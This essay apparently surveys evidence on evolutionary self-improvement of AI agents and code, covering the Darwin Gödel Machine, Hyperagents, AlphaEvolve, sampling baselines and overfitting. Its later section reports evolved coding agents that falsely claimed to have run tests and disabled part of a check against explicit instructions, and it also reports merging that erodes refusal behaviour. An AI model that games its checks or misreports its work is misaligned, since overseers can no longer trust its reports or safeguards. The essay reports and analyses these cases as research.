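The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on being tested on the same skill it needs to edit itself. If the tasks were writing poems, getting better at them would not necessarily make it better at changing its own code. In addition, people wrote the instructions to o1 specifically for coding benchmarks, and the search could not change them.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, makes this part of the system editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that solves tasks, and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. In the first version, the task agent makes a single model call, and the meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before. Hyperagents can edit their prompts, tools, memory, error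 handling and sequence of model calls, but not the tasks, the scoring, the underlying model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also can't change how parents are selected.

This freedom brought no clear advantage in coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original system had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The other two tasks were predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. In training, the reward functions had to teach the robot to walk forward, but the final test required a new one that taught it to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs.

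| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The accuracy figures in one of the agents' stored notes imply that half the papers in that set had been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. Hyperagents therefore did about as well as the hand-adapted system,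 without needing people to adapt them to each task.

The most direct test of whether a meta agent had become better at improving task agents used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one outperformed the initial task agent. They call this measure improvement@50.

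| What the experiment carried over from earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never encountered mathematics grading. This is good evidence that the search had produced a better improver, and much clearer evidence than the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations. When Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, there was no improvement.

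The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The measure therefore combines the ability to make the program produce valid answers with the ability to make those answers more accurate. Starting from a working grader would separate the two. Zhang and colleagues ran such a search, using an existing human-designed grader and a meta agent from an earlier run. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, a much smaller gain.

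The evolved meta agents had also added features that would plausibly help with any task, including a memory for conclusions and plans, and a record of scores across generations with a function that checked whether scores were still rising. In one memory entry, the agent recorded that its last change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and planned stricter criteria for the next version.

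To test whether such improvements build on each other, Zhang and colleagues ran the full search on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change. Searches that began with hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and searches that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not significant. The searches from scratch almost caught up, whereas the gap should have grown clearly larger if better improvers kept producing still better ones at a growing rate.

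This is only weak evidence against acceleration. With five pairs of runs, the test can't reach significance unless all five differ in the same direction, and both groups may have been approaching the limit of what the underlying model could do. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Evo-Bench and larger budgets

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different language models improve an agent's harness. Each model starts with the same simple harness, which runs a fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and gives it only a shell tool and a way to submit the final answer. The improving model works through a separate harness that it can't change, so the benchmark tests how well it improves another agent rather than itself. It can measure its progress on 160 tasks, and its final score comes from 448 others, which cover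 web search, office work and general agent tasks.

The best improver, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a set of human-built harnesses. Web search contributed about 13 of the 16.6 points, largely because the starting harness had no web tools. Office tasks improved by only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which better harnesses tend to score higher, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human-built harness by 59.4 to 56.3. Huang and colleagues call this a milestone, but the lead is two tasks out of 64.

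Changes to a harness can improve performance on one kind of task and reduce it on another. When Qwen3.7-Max revised a harness that ran the stronger GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. When GLM-5.2 revised a harness for itself, the overall score rose to 48.4 and the general score to 80.3.

The main experiments allowed 48 hours, 20 iterations and 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 two smaller budgets, one of 24 hours, 10 iterations and 500 steps, and the other of 36 hours, 15 iterations and 750 steps. Both models' final scores rose with each increase in the budget. The average of the best validation score so far rose quickly for GLM-5.2 up to 36 hours and then levelled off, while Qwen3.7-Max improved more steadily. The scores on new tasks are better evidence, because a best score so far can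 never fall and its average therefore tends to rise in longer runs anyway.

These results suggest that more searching still helped after 24 hours, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only one run and the limits on time, iterations and steps all changed together. In the main experiment, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 iterations and barely 200 steps, so the higher limits on iterations and steps probably can't explain its gain between 36 and 48 hours. That gain may have come from the extra time or from a luckier run.

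Many models found their best designs early and then made harmful changes. Higher spending also brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500 per run, not counting the model that solved the tasks, while GLM-5.2 came within three points of it for under $40. These results do not look like self-accelerating improvement, but Evo-Bench could not have detected it, because the model making the changes stays the same throughout.

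### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

A search can also improve the code that trains and runs AI models. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has had its clearest practical results in this area. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the fitness function (the evaluator), which can return several scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the following loop in *AlphaEvolve*.

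1. Draw a parent program from the database, along with some other successful programs for inspiration.
2. Put these into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user.
3. Have a Gemini model write changes to the parent, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
4. Run the new program through the evaluator, starting with small or easy tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
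5. Store the program and its scores in the database, and return to step 1.

AlphaEvolve gets many of its ideas from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and occasional better ones from the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), its database keeps programs varied with methods such as islands and MAP-Elites. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of outputs, and can test one program for about 100 hours of computing time.

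AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, which can be very reliable for some problems. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm in this setting. Anyone can verify that result exactly, whereas an agent's benchmark score depends partly on luck. The speed of a program is also fairly easy to measure.

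At Google, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google Cloud. It also made an important kernel (a small, heavily used routine) in Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

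Google DeepMind (2026) says that AlphaEvolve has since contributed to the design of Google's next generation of AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Klarna's gain is much larger than Google's, perhaps because its code had been less thoroughly optimised. According to Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve*, the system took two days to improve a cache policy, a job that can take people months. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, notes that the company made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026. Nearly all these figures come from Google, which has a commercial interest in them.

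Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's programs, so training Gemini faster could in principle feed back into the search. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini should also find better improvements. But the kernel sped up Gemini's training without making Gemini more capable, and a 1% saving has little effect on when the next model arrives. If every generation brought another 1% saving, halving the training time would take about 69 generations.

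People also do much of the work in each round. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. A faster search doesn't shorten that work unless it also helps people decide what to search for.

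## Does evolution beat repeated sampling, and do its gains last?

Every search described so far calls a capable model many times and keeps the best result. Scores would rise even if selection and inheritance contributed nothing, because the best of many independent attempts is usually much better than an average one. To show that evolution helps, an experiment needs a control in which the same model makes independent attempts with the same budget. In architecture search, random search came close to the leading methods once researchers ran that comparison properly.

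### How far repetition alone goes

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this chance is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. A search that generates 500 candidates will therefore almost certainly solve a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries, even if it picks parents badly.

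The same happens with graded scores. Suppose the scores of a model's programs are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10 programs will average 57.7, the best of 100 will average 62.5, and the best of 1,000 will average 66.2. A chart of the best score so far would look like learning, with fast progress at first and then occasional new records. The first 100 programs bring the best score 12.5 points above the mean, on average, but the next 100 add only 1.2.

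Inheritance can do much better than repeated sampling when a solution has parts that the search can find separately. Suppose a program needs three improvements, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of containing each one. Repeated sampling would produce all three together about once in 1,000 tries. A search that finds one improvement, keeps it and looks for the next would need about ten tries for each, or 30 in total.

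This advantage depends on each improvement raising the score and on later edits preserving earlier improvements. It also shrinks as the model gets better. If the model made each improvement 90% of the time, 73% of single attempts would contain all three.

### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared systems that evolve programs with two simple alternatives. The first is independent sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, picks some at random from those that ran without errors, and shows them to the model when requesting the next batch. New programs can therefore inherit from earlier ones, but better programs are no more likely to be chosen as parents.

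The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat an evolutionary system with the same budget. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE was built for machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks | Budget for each method | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
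| 10 optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The machine-learning competitions are the most informative because the two baselines performed differently there. Independent sampling did clearly worse than AIDE, while sequential sampling did about as well. Seeing earlier programs apparently helped, but choosing the best ones as parents added little. These results are stronger evidence against elaborate selection rules than against inheritance.

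One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so its results are unlikely to be due to incompetent use. However, Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and a single run can do badly by chance. The baselines also fell well short of AlphaEvolve on some problems. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, while both baselines reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

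That guidance can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Another problem asks for the lowest possible bound in an inequality. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

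Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent scaffolds, which are sequences of model calls for answering a question. ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling each chose a scaffold using the 2024 AIME competition, and the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 competition. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% for all three. They also tested majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy dropped by only about 5%, and it beat every scaffold the searches had found.

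The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. They scored each scaffold on three answers per question, and Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 answers per question. That implies a standard deviation of at least 2 points with three answers, so the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is. After ten fresh evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

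Their remedy is an evaluation cascade, which tests every scaffold briefly and then retests only the best fifth thoroughly. This costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. With the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Giving each method the same number of programs can still favour evolution, because an evolved program takes more tokens to produce. Its prompt includes the parent and some other programs from the archive, while independent sampling needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, using the logs of 600 runs across three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independently sampled one took 4,000 to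 6,000. With equal tokens, independent sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts.

The table shows the best evolved program's lead over the best independent one. Each range covers OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Task | Lead with equal programs | Lead with equal tokens |
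|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Broadcasting data between cloud sites | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 0% | 0% |

When evolution and repeated sampling used equal numbers of tokens, evolution's average lead across all 15 comparisons fell only from 9% to 7%, although Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage largely vanishes. Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference. One evolved transaction scheduler had scored about five times as high as the best independently sampled program by scheduling just 3 of the 300 transactions. Once programs had to schedule every transaction, the evolutionary system that produced it led by 2%.

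A lead of 4% would also be substantial on circle packing, where all the methods in Gideoni and colleagues' tests finished within 0.2% of each other. The comparison stopped while evolution was still improving, and the last doubling of the number of independent programs had added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% elsewhere. A longer comparison would therefore probably have increased evolution's lead.

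Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers usually charge less for reading a prompt than for writing an answer, and most of evolution's extra tokens are in the prompts. If both methods spent the same amount of money, independent sampling would probably get fewer than six times as many attempts as evolution.

### Evolved harnesses against extra attempts

A circle-packing program only has to work once, but a harness should also help with tasks outside the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares evolved harnesses with giving the agent more attempts. Each method could attempt each of the 89 command-line tasks for agents in Terminal-Bench 2.1 up to five times. The evolutionary method, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), revises a single harness for all tasks after each round.

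The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved with three language models. In the first column, the agent got no feedback from the tasks' tests and submitted one answer. In the second, it got that feedback, and a task counted as solved if any of its five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
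| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving one harness for all tasks helped less than extra attempts in both settings. Even the rise to 79.0% came mostly from having five attempts, since the evolved harnesses solved an average of 69.7% of tasks per attempt, only two percentage points more than the starting harness.

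Extra attempts are needed on every new task, while an improved harness can be reused, so a fairer test of the harness is whether it helps with new tasks. When the search used 45 tasks for evolution and 10 for selecting the winner, average success on the other 34 was 63.2% both before and after. This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because 34 tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few points and the search lasted only five rounds.

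Revising the harness worked much better in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out each game's rules by playing, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. On the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could revise only its solution and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames of the game. On five longer simulation games, the average gains were 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 9% with GPT-5.4.

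In these games, each agent improved one harness for one game, with no population to select from. The comparison did not include independent attempts or test the harnesses on new games. The results show that agents can accumulate useful tools when a task gives frequent feedback, but not that evolution produces a generally better agent.

### When building on earlier attempts helps

Inheritance should help most when a model can make each improvement on its own but rarely makes all of them at once. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by dividing a fixed number of model calls between breadth and depth. With 128 calls, a search can write 128 separate programs, make 128 successive revisions or, in between, run 16 generations of eight programs. Each generation starts from the best program so far.

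They ran each setting ten times on three geometry problems and scaled the scores so that 1 equals the best published result. With Qwen3 8B and 128 calls, the best division beat separate programs by 0.12 on circle packing and 0.10 on a problem about spacing points evenly. The true gains are probably slightly smaller, because these figures use whichever division turned out best. With 512 calls, separate programs came within 0.02 of the best division on the spacing problem.

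The best division depended on the problem. Circle packing favoured many successive revisions, while the spacing problem needed a balance between revisions and new attempts. Xing and colleagues suggest that good approaches to the spacing problem are rare among first attempts, so a search needs several starting points before refining any. A weak model may not find even one. On the Heilbronn problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote no valid program in 512 calls with two of the evolutionary systems, so those systems had no valid program to improve.

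Single runs were unreliable even with a capable model. Qwen3 8B averaged 0.68 on the Heilbronn problem when it always revised the best program, because some runs got stuck early. Spreading the same 512 calls at random over ten parallel runs raised the average to 0.72, and giving more calls to the promising runs raised it to between 0.85 and 0.87. This suggests that selection between runs can help, although the standard errors on those highest averages were 0.10 or more.

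Differences between language models also suggest that evolutionary search is more than repeated sampling. If it were only that, models with equally good first attempts should end up with similar results. Zhang and colleagues studied 15 models and measured each model's initial ability by the best of 12 answers. This ability correlated with the final result, but models that started almost level often finished far apart. How often a run beat its own record explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as initial ability did, though this is partly true by definition, since a run that keeps setting records will tend to finish high. Mixing models within a search provided stronger evidence, because it changed the results in the direction the researchers expected.

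### What changes during a search

Inheritance also requires that later edits preserve earlier gains. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the runs. Some repetition is harmless, because common lines recur in almost any program, but much of it probably wastes effort on discarded ideas.

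The most frequent edits adjusted numerical settings, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. Changes that restructured a program or made it more efficient each had about 1.6 times the odds of an improvement. Adding an external library had 3.6 times the odds, though this figure is less certain because automatic and human labels for that kind of edit did not agree well.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress on mathematical problems came from numerical tuning alone. They took programs from the middle of a run, kept the structure fixed and let a standard optimiser adjust the numbers, with 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of the 15 cases compared. Late evolution therefore achieved little that a method using less compute couldn't. But the optimiser started from programs that evolution had produced, so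 the test doesn't show that the earlier structural changes were unnecessary.

They also reran the model calls that had produced 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model rarely wrote the same program again, and the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The inherited programs in the prompt evidently helped, but part of each record was luck.

### What recombination can reach

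The strongest theoretical case for evolution is that recombination can produce solutions that sampling almost never would. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, starting from the fact that an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. In a long answer, unusually likely and unlikely steps tend to balance out, so nearly all sampled answers have a total close to the average. Under their assumptions, the chance of sampling an answer far from this average falls exponentially with the answer's length. An answer spliced together from parts of two others has a much better chance of being that far from the average.

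Suppose a model begins half of its proofs with algebra and half with geometry, and switches methods partway through one proof in 1,000. It will write a proof that begins with algebra and ends with geometry about once in 2,000 attempts. Joining the first half of one random proof to the second half of another produces that combination a quarter of the time.

Most such combinations would make no sense, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual answer isn't necessarily correct. So their method, BES, has the model divide a problem into smaller goals that can be checked separately, and it favours parents that achieve different goals. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell when recombination was left out. Leaving out the smaller goals made BES about as bad as ordinary training or worse, so recombination needs a score that measures partial progress.

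The probability argument covers direct splicing, but for programs and competition mathematics, BES has a model write the combination, which makes the result another sample from the model with a better prompt. Adding BES to ShinkaEvolve still raised its average result on circle packing from 2.478 to 2.623 over three runs with the same budget. On competition mathematics, BES beat a majority vote by only 1 to 3 points.

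BES was most useful where ordinary sampling almost always failed. Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO on questions that require facts from several documents. In 93% of the groups of sampled answers, every answer was wrong, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Training lowered the model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1% with ordinary sampling but raised it to 9.1% with BES. BES took nearly five times as long per training step, but extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a tree search that took even longer reached only 4.3%.

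### What sixteen evolved agents gained and lost

An agent's average score can rise even though it no longer solves some tasks it used to solve. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses in 16 evolved agents, all using GPT-5.4, one for each combination of four methods (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA), two harnesses (MiniSWE and Codex) and two benchmarks. The search could edit MiniSWE's source code, but in Codex it could change only outer parts such as prompts and settings. The benchmarks were a set of 97 banking tasks and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks.

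Each agent attempted every task eight times. Reliability is the average success rate, and coverage is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. The table compares each evolved agent with its starting version and gives the changes in reliability and coverage in percentage points.

| Benchmark and harness | Method | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained / lost | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
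| Banking, MiniSWE | AHE | +5.4 | +11.3 | 15 / 4 | +15% |
| | HyperAgents | +5.2 | +3.1 | 13 / 10 | +6% |
| | A-Evolve | −1.2 | +1.0 | 7 / 6 | −11% |
| | GEPA | +0.8 | +4.1 | 10 / 6 | +27% |
| Banking, Codex | AHE | +5.9 | +6.2 | 12 / 6 | +13% |
| | HyperAgents | +6.6 | +9.3 | 11 / 2 | +11% |
| | A-Evolve | −2.2 | +1.0 | 9 / 8 | −4% |
| | GEPA | −0.8 | −3.1 | 6 / 9 | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench, MiniSWE | AHE | +4.4 | +1.1 | 4 / 3 | −18% |
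| | HyperAgents | +1.8 | −1.1 | 3 / 4 | −15% |
| | A-Evolve | +2.1 | 0.0 | 2 / 2 | +2% |
| | GEPA | +2.7 | +2.2 | 4 / 2 | −10% |
| Terminal-Bench, Codex | AHE | +2.1 | +1.1 | 5 / 4 | +10% |
| | HyperAgents | +2.7 | −3.4 | 2 / 5 | +25% |
| | A-Evolve | −2.0 | −2.2 | 1 / 3 | +15% |
| | GEPA | −1.8 | −3.4 | 2 / 5 | +14% |

Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 agents and coverage in 10. Only five of the reliability gains are more than twice their standard error, estimated from how much success rates varied between the eight rounds, and all five came from AHE or HyperAgents. Each combination had only one search, so a second search with the same method could have ended differently.

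All 16 agents lost some tasks that their starting version had solved. For example, HyperAgents raised reliability on the banking tasks by 5.2 points with MiniSWE, but gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of these losses must be due to chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent took the test twice, the task would appear gained or lost about half the time. Chance is less likely to explain differences as large as 15 tasks gained and 4 lost.

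On both benchmarks, GEPA improved both measures with MiniSWE and lowered both with Codex. GEPA may need access to the source code to work well, but none of its four changes in reliability is clearly larger than chance variation. In all four settings, its searches cost at least one and a half times as much as any other method's.

Eight of the 11 agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. The extra cost can still be worthwhile if the agent needs fewer attempts. AHE's MiniSWE agent solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four attempts. The starting agent solved 54.6% in eight attempts, at a higher total cost.

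Rejecting every candidate with noticeable losses would discard many good agents. Wang and colleagues tested a stricter rule on 16 archives from earlier searches, accepting a candidate only if its average success improved and its losses stayed small. This rule kept the best candidate in 6 archives, compared with 15 under the original rules.

Wang and colleagues let several evolved agents produce three children each, and the highest-scoring parent never had the children that improved most on average. This supports keeping weaker agents in the archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

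Wang and colleagues also built AGE, a revised version of A-Evolve that uses losses to break ties between parents and requires the model to explain what each edit should change and preserve. AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings, but its agents still lost between one and five tasks. It needs a test on new benchmarks, since they designed it after studying results on these ones.

### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

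Wang and colleagues also kept some tasks in each benchmark out of the search. Reliability on these held-out tasks improved for ten of the 16 agents, including seven of the eight from AHE and HyperAgents. On the banking tasks, AHE's two agents gained 7 and 6 points on the training tasks and about 4 and 5 on the 27 held-out tasks. HyperAgents' two agents gained 7 and 8 points on the training tasks but only about 0 and 2 on the held-out tasks, so most of their improvement was specific to the training tasks.

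AHE's results look better here than in the earlier test on Terminal-Bench, where it made no difference on new tasks. The longer search may explain this. The earlier search lasted five rounds, while the later study's two best AHE agents on Terminal-Bench appeared only in generations 18 and 20.

The gains did not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested the banking agents on τ²-bench, another set of tasks with tools and simulated users, and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. Average reliability across the 16 agents had risen by 2.0 points on the original benchmarks but fell by 0.1 points on the new ones. Coverage fell for seven of the eight banking agents and rose for seven of the eight Terminal-Bench agents, by up to 8 points.

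Individual programs can also overfit the tests used to select them. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs that four systems found for programming contest problems and rescored them on private tests that the searches had not used. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. In one contest, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both made changes that improved their public scores, but OpenEvolve's changes raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its private rating by 1,610.

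### The minimum evidence for a claim

To show convincingly that an evolutionary search improved an AI system, researchers need to compare the search with repeated sampling, using the same model, prompt, starting point and total budget. They should report that budget in tokens and money as well as in candidates, and include failed candidates, repeated calls and scoring. They should also run the whole search several times and report the average and the spread, because one run can succeed or get stuck by luck.

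The final candidate then needs testing on tasks that were not used in the search or to choose the winner. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers, for example ten for each of 30 questions. Even 300 independent answers can leave a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way, so confirming a gain of 2 or 3 points takes more answers. Researchers should report the average score, the cost per attempt, and how many tasks the candidate newly solves or no longer solves compared with the starting agent. Testing the unchanged starting agent twice would show how many of these gains and losses to expect from chance.

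## Unintended traits that selection can favour

Larger test sets and repeated runs protect a search against lucky scores, but they don't help when the scoring procedure consistently rewards the wrong thing. Selection keeps whatever raises the score, so a trick that exploits a flaw in the fitness function can spread through a population just as a real improvement does. Traits that don't affect the score can also spread if they are introduced by changes that raise it. GEPA's prompts, for example, grew longer because useful edits also added extra text and nothing penalised length.

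### How a small scoring error spreads

Suppose a search generates 1,000 programs, and 100 of them solve the task. The scorer passes all 100 and 2% of the 900 bad ones, so 18 of the 118 survivors, or 15%, are bad. On a harder task, with only 10 good programs in 1,000, about 20 bad ones would pass, and two thirds of the survivors would be bad. Trying more candidates also makes it more likely that at least one bad program gets through. The chance is 18% with ten bad programs and 98% with 200.

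Whether the bad programs spread depends on why they passed. If they passed by luck, their children have no advantage, and a second test removes nearly all of them. If they exploited a repeatable flaw in the scorer, their children can inherit the trick. Suppose the survivors produce 1,000 children, each contributing the same number. Suppose also that an edit leaves a real solution working in 60% of cases but leaves the trick working in 90%, because the trick is simpler, and that 2% of the children that inherit neither newly exploit the flaw.

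| Generation | Good survivors | Bad survivors | Bad share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 2 | 508 | 144 | 22% |
| 3 | 467 | 206 | 31% |
| 4 | 417 | 281 | 40% |
| 5 | 358 | 368 | 51% |

The number of programs that pass rises in every generation, from 118 to 726, so a chart of the pass rate would show steady progress. Yet the number that solve the task falls after the second generation. How quickly the bad programs take over depends on the invented figures of 60% and 90%, but their share will grow whenever the trick survives editing better than the solution does.

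### Gamed scores, from simulated creatures to coding agents

Researchers who evolved simulated creatures ran into this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, collects their anecdotes, and a forum post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, lists similar cases. Creatures scored on jumping learned to spin while falling. Simulated swimmers twitched in a way that built up errors in the physics program, and these errors pushed them forward. A program playing tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board played extremely distant moves, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash.

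The same process also produced solutions that people welcomed. When a walking robot had to move without its feet touching the ground, it crawled on its elbows. Selection favoured both this gait and the tic-tac-toe trick because they raised the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the code of coding agents, produced a more recent case. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. The false record then became part of the agent's own input, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. The researchers created a score to measure this fault and had the system try to improve it. Many of the resulting agents reduced the fault, but some disabled part of the check instead, including one that got a perfect score despite explicit instructions to leave that part alone.

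This happened in a side experiment, not in the main benchmark runs, and the researchers caught it by reading the record of changes. The random mutation in the older cases could find a flaw only by accident, but a language model can read code and change the part that lowers its score, so the share of bad candidates that pass may be higher when a language model writes the mutations. The check was also vulnerable because it relied on part of the code that the agents could edit, whereas they could not edit the rules Zhang and colleagues used to select parents.

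### Safety behaviour in merged models

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive text. Merging methods treat the resulting weight changes like any others. If the fitness function covers only mathematics or coding, preserving those changes does not improve a merge recipe's score, and weakening them may improve it if the model sometimes refuses harmless questions.

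In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's poor safety behaviour along with its skills.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers merged the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their base models at mixing ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. On ToxiGen, which tests for abusive text about social groups, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off at roughly the base models' scores of 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The merged models had therefore not gained dangerous knowledge, but WMDP doesn't test whether they became more willing to share it.

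The paper argues that the base model sets a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, so merging it with an instruction-tuned model adds no new risk to the world. This is a fair point about determined attackers, but it is less reassuring for someone who installs the merged model and expects it to be as cautious as the instruction-tuned one. The paper also claims that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. This doesn't follow, because a merge could combine the base model's lack of caution with the tuned model's greater skill at carrying out requests.

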